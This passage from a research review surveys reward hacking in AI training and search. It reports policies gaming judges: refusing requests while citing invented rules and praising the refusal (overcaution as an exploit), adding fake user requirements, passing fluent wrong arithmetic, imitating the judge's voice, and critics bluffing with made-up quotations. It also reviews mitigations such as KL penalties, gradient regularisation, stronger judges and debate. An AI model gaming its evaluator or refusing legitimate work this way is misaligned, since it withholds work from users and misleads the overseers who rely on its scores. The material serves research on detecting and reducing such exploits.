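A search can also exploit a mechanical score. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues of agents that repeatedly revised code using results from running it. In 73.8% of optimisation runs on KernelBench (graphics-processor programs) and 46.8% on ALE-Bench (algorithm problems), the measured score improved but performance on the real task did not. PROCTOR uses most of its mechanical rules to block changes rather than to score them, so the proposer has less reason to exploit them. A change can still get past the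 rules, for example by using wording the program doesn't recognise to tell the system to open a file.

The evidence in Wahi's field report comes from the author's own production systems and one family of models. The test sets range from 9 to 100 cases, and most have fewer than 20. Each pass rate comes from a single run. Other researchers can't repeat the experiments because the systems are private. The report also doesn't compare these loops with the same loops run without PROCTOR's safeguards. It shows that these failures can happen, but not how common they are or how much PROCTOR reduces them.

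A separate measure of quality can catch problems that held-out cases miss. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends that developers report final results with a different judge or rubric from the one that guided the search. A second judge can expose a shortcut that works only on the first, though it may miss preferences that both share. *VeriEvolve* (2026) describes newer systems that improve their evaluators during the search. One of them, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, keeps each evaluator fixed for a period and replaces it only after testing the new one against held-out trusted answers.

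## How training a model's weights exploits a judge

A search that exploits a judge produces one bad text, whereas training that does so gives the model a habit it carries into every later answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices between pairs of answers, and then trained a policy against one of these smaller models.

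The imitator's score kept rising during training. The gold score, from the large model, rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. This is *overoptimisation*. Gao and colleagues measured how far training had moved the policy by its KL divergence from the starting model, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

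R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel them. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The gold score then peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5, and by d = 12.2 the policy is no better than when it started.

Random errors can't explain the fall, because in the simple model described earlier they slow the gains in quality but never reverse them.

Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no clear law for the amount of data. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train a policy directly on preferred and rejected answers, so leaving out the separate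 reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

### Judges that reason before scoring

The reward models of 2022 produced a number without reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with language models as judges. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out reasoning modelled on the gold judge's. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained against these Qwen3 judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

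Training against judges that scored without reasoning repeated the 2022 pattern. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, but their gold scores collapsed. With a larger judge, gold scores peaked higher and took longer to collapse.

With the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned first, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the answers to find out why. The policies had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented rule against it and then praise their own refusal. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected from one policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, used this strategy.

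The gold judge kept giving high scores after several rewrites of its prompt, including one aimed at this pattern. The pattern also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge for Arena-Hard-V2, which is a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and close behind OpenAI's o3, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

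The gold judge therefore stopped being a reliable measure of quality in this experiment. A developer who watched only its scores, or who also checked them with GPT-4.1, would have concluded that training had gone well.

The next table shows how closely each of seven judges agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers, and the gold scores of the policies trained using that judge. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect.

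| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 8B, short reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Lower than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Lower than with long reasoning |
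| 8B, long reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | High, through deception |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | High, through deception |

Policies trained with the highest-agreement judge collapsed, while a policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, whose agreement was nearly four points lower, reached a high gold score. Agreement on ordinary answers did not predict what would happen once a policy began writing unusual ones. The high scores in the last two rows don't mean the answers were better, either.

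### Training against comparisons

Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy against 8-billion-parameter judges that compare two answers. These judges picked the gold judge's winner 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. For each prompt, the policy wrote a group of answers, and the reward for each was the share of the others it beat. Because the judge had to compare every pair, training took about six times as long as it did when a judge scored each answer separately.

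The average win rate within a group is always about one half, however good the answers are, so the reward can't show whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues instead tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

The results matched those from judges that score each answer separately. The policy trained with a judge that didn't reason exploited that judge severely, and the policy trained with a reasoning judge earned a high gold score by deception. On Arena-Hard-V2, the second policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both. It exploited the comparison by adding requirements to the user's request that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as genuine and to penalise the other answer for missing them.

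*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Google DeepMind in which the policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions to a mathematics problem than when it assessed solutions one at a time, with the same number of judgements. Kenton and colleagues had expected comparison to make the judge harder to fool, because a correct solution might expose the other's mistake. They conclude that the judge chose between solutions on grounds other than correctness. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it fits the earlier finding by Tripathi and colleagues that changes of style reverse comparisons more often than they reverse scores.

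### Wrong answers that look right

In school mathematics a program can check the final answer, so exploitation is easy to measure. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of word problems, in 12 policy-judge pairings. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and replied yes or no without reasoning. The table shows six of the pairings and a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. Both measures use 200 problems not used in training. Accuracy is the share of the policy's answers that were correct, and acceptance is the share that the judge passed.

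| Judge | Policy | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after 150 steps | Acceptance at start | Acceptance after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% | 2% | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 1.5B | 61% | 44% | 65% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% | 61% | 66% | 78% |
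| None: correct answers rewarded | 1.5B | 61% | 65% | – | – |

Acceptance rose in every pairing where Wang recorded it. Accuracy stayed flat or fell, and no pairing gained more than 4 points on average at any stage. On a larger set of 500 problems, rewarding correct answers raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy could have learned more from a better signal. The smaller policy gained too little from correct rewards to support the same conclusion.

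The 7-billion-parameter judge was the hardest to fool, but it still accepted wrong answers like the following. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly works out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then writes 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The prose is as fluent as in a correct solution.

Wang's comparison of two judge-policy pairings suggests that how easily a judge is exploited depends more on its own quality than on the gap between judge and policy, so a weak judge may not be safe even for training a weaker policy. One pairing had a 3-billion-parameter judge, about six times the size of its 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The other had a 7-billion-parameter judge, about five times the size of its 1.5-billion-parameter policy. If the gap mattered most, the smaller judge should have lasted at least as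 long as the larger one. Instead, it was halfway to accepting every wrong answer after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger judge.

Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones at the start were less deeply fooled by the end (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation with the gap was −0.30, which could be chance. This suggests that judge quality is the better predictor, but Wang calculates the gap partly from judge quality, and 12 pairings are too few to separate the two statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about weak judges that oversee stronger models. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening a judge made exploitation faster, but weakening a judge both lowers its quality and changes the gap.

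A judge's size is only a rough guide to its quality. Wang measured how much the acceptance of wrong answers rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this share was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports the same pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges also passed 55% of the wrong answers, even though it required unanimous approval.

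Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without written reasoning. This left more room for the judge to overstate accuracy, because the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy, that limit is 80 points. When the policy could reason and began at 84%, the limit was 16 points and the observed gap was about 9.

### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

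A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first one a policy will exploit from its *exposure*:

exposure = N × p × f

Suppose a policy generates N responses per training step, a share p of them contain a given pattern, and the judge wrongly accepts a share f of those. Training then rewards the pattern N × p × f times per step.

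Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step, 4.4% of them follow some empty pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern 1.5% of the time. Exposure, the expected number of times training rewards the pattern per step, is 256 × 0.044 × 0.015, or about 0.17. That amounts to about 50 rewards over 300 steps. These are the highest figures Lyu and colleagues estimated for Qwen3.8-27B, and they left that judge out of the training runs because they expected no exploitation. If a judge accepted the pattern 60% of the time, exposure would be about 6.8, and training would reward the pattern about 2,000 times over 300 steps. In the main experiments, a pattern took hold after 234 to 804 rewards, and none took hold with an initial exposure below 1.9.

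These experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges and 14 known patterns of response that contain no mathematical work but that some judges mark as correct. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which combines how often the policy produces a pattern with how often the judge accepts it. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs and the one the policy produced most often in only two, and in five runs it was neither.

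Such patterns are naturally rare. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 in 174,760 responses from the original policy, and unaltered policies did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. They therefore planted the patterns in about a quarter of the examples used in the policy's earlier training. In six further runs they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of examples, and exposure was again enough to identify which took hold first in all six. In four more runs they blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, and they correctly predicted which remaining pattern would take hold first in three of them.

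All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO explains why. When a judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

An accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of answers, as it might on hard problems, and about 0.7 if it accepts 65%. An empty answer that the judge accepts therefore changes the policy much more when few honest attempts succeed. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy ones in none. A developer who audits a judge should therefore include the hardest prompts planned for training.

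A judge's accuracy was again a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge scored 97.9% on a standard test of its verdicts, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited the model it was built from in only one of three runs, although that model scored lower on the test, at 93.3%.

Exposure can forecast only the first pattern to take hold, and only if someone has thought to measure that pattern. In several runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more readily later replaced it. Exposure would also be harder to define for open-ended writing, where *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length as typical exploits. That paper studies them by planting known biases in a judge and observing how they lead to exploitation.

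### Restraining the policy

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early, in that the policy drifted less but was no better at any given distance from the starting model. In Liu and colleagues' longer runs, it did not prevent exploitation.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, got better results from the penalty and better ones still from an alternative. They argue that exploits are often narrow peaks, where a high reward depends on some odd detail of format and small changes to the weights would lose it. Their method, *gradient regularisation*, steers training towards broader peaks by maximising

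J − γ‖∇J‖².

J is the average reward from the judge, ∇J is how steeply J changes with the weights, and γ sets the strength of the restraint. At each step, the method calculates the gradient at the current weights and at slightly shifted ones, then uses the difference to move towards weights where J changes less steeply. In one test this lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which mattered little because writing the answers took 7.4 seconds.

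The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K after training. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. An exact check of the answer provides a comparison.

| Restraint | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, exact check | 1.5B policy, exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
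| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without restraint, the larger policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems, even though its judge had the correct answers. The KL penalty prevented this, and gradient regularisation recovered most of the accuracy that an exact check would have given. Gradient regularisation also gave the best results with trained reward models. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against reference answers was 44.2% with no restraint, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation.

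Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour an error that covers a broad, flat region. A general preference for longer answers, which they did not test, might be such an error because it rewards many different wordings and doesn't depend on one detail.

### Better judges

A more accurate judge leaves less to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They compared GPT-4o-mini and the stronger gpt-oss-120b as judges, using a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the gold standard. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria the policy had newly earned credit for and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

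With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

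The strong judge could not make up for gaps in the list of criteria. Strong judges that used the list preferred the trained policy to the original model, while strong judges without it preferred the original. The trained policy's answers had become more complete according to the list, but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria at each training step, so that a policy can't rely on a template that fits the full list. This makes the list harder to game but doesn't add the missing criteria.

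Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when to stop training without a better judge. The policy writes answers with the criteria in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the criteria. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, although the weak judge's scores were still rising.

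Changing the judge's procedure can help as much as changing the judge. Zhou told a judge to solve each problem itself and then compare its result with the policy's answer. The judge could see the policy's solution while it worked and apparently followed it, accepting 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted only 1.2%, and this procedure kept false acceptances at zero when Zhou used it during training. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on the problems the policy gets wrong. The procedure therefore needs a judge that can solve the task and a task with one correct answer, so it doesn't apply to writing a product description.

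### Debate training

If the judge can't solve the task, the policy might help it. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems with a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the debate version, the same model writes a solution and, in a second role, criticises it. The judge reads both before deciding whether the final answer is right, and it votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, the writer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic's reward rises when it exposes errors that the judge would otherwise miss.

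Without a critic, the policy soon began to write comments in the voice of the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. Rewards rose while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed near that peak. Training on correct answers achieved 77.3%, so adding the critic closed 45% of the gap.

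Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Debate trained more slowly, however, and some of the exploitation of the judge shifted to the critic. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solution's writer reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

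### What carries over to comparisons with rationales

Most of this evidence comes from policies with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and from judges that assess one answer at a time, often in mathematics. Larger policies are not obviously safer. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern in policies with up to 32 billion parameters, and Kenton and colleagues' policy was more capable than all the others. It is unclear whether larger policies find subtler exploits, because these studies mostly detected exploits that people could recognise.

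The evidence on comparisons comes from two experiments, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Kenton and colleagues. Comparing answers did not protect the judge from exploitation in either one. The reason may be how GRPO works. If a judge correctly fails all eight answers in a group, the policy gets no learning signal from them, but a judge that must pick winners rewards the most persuasive wrong answer, so training continues even when the answers differ only in style.

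Exposure should also apply to comparisons if f is redefined as the chance that a pattern beats a typical rival. A text search then looks more fragile than training in one respect, because a loop with one incumbent can adopt an exploit after a single wrong verdict, while Lyu and colleagues' policies needed hundreds of rewards before an exploit took hold. But the damage in a search is confined to a text that a person can read and correct.

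The rationale plays a smaller part in training than in a search. In these experiments only the reward reached the policy, so bad advice in a rationale could not mislead it directly. Reasoning before the verdict still mattered, as the contrast between Liu and colleagues' judges shows. Some training methods do pass on written criticism. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge to compare a model's answer with a high-quality reference, choose the better one and write a critique of the model's answer for another model to read. Such a critique could speed up learning but also reveal what the judge favours, as a rationale can in a search. None of the studies described here measured that risk in training.

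Rationales can also help developers detect exploitation. As Kenton and colleagues' policy learned to fool its judge, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the policy's own steps, although the judge's weights never changed. A developer who tracked the length and content of these replies could have noticed the problem while rewards were still rising. But a judge that has been fooled can still give a sensible-looking rationale. When gpt-oss-120b gave full marks to a refusal to write a simple essay, its rationale was that the rules forbade such essays, but the policy had invented those rules.
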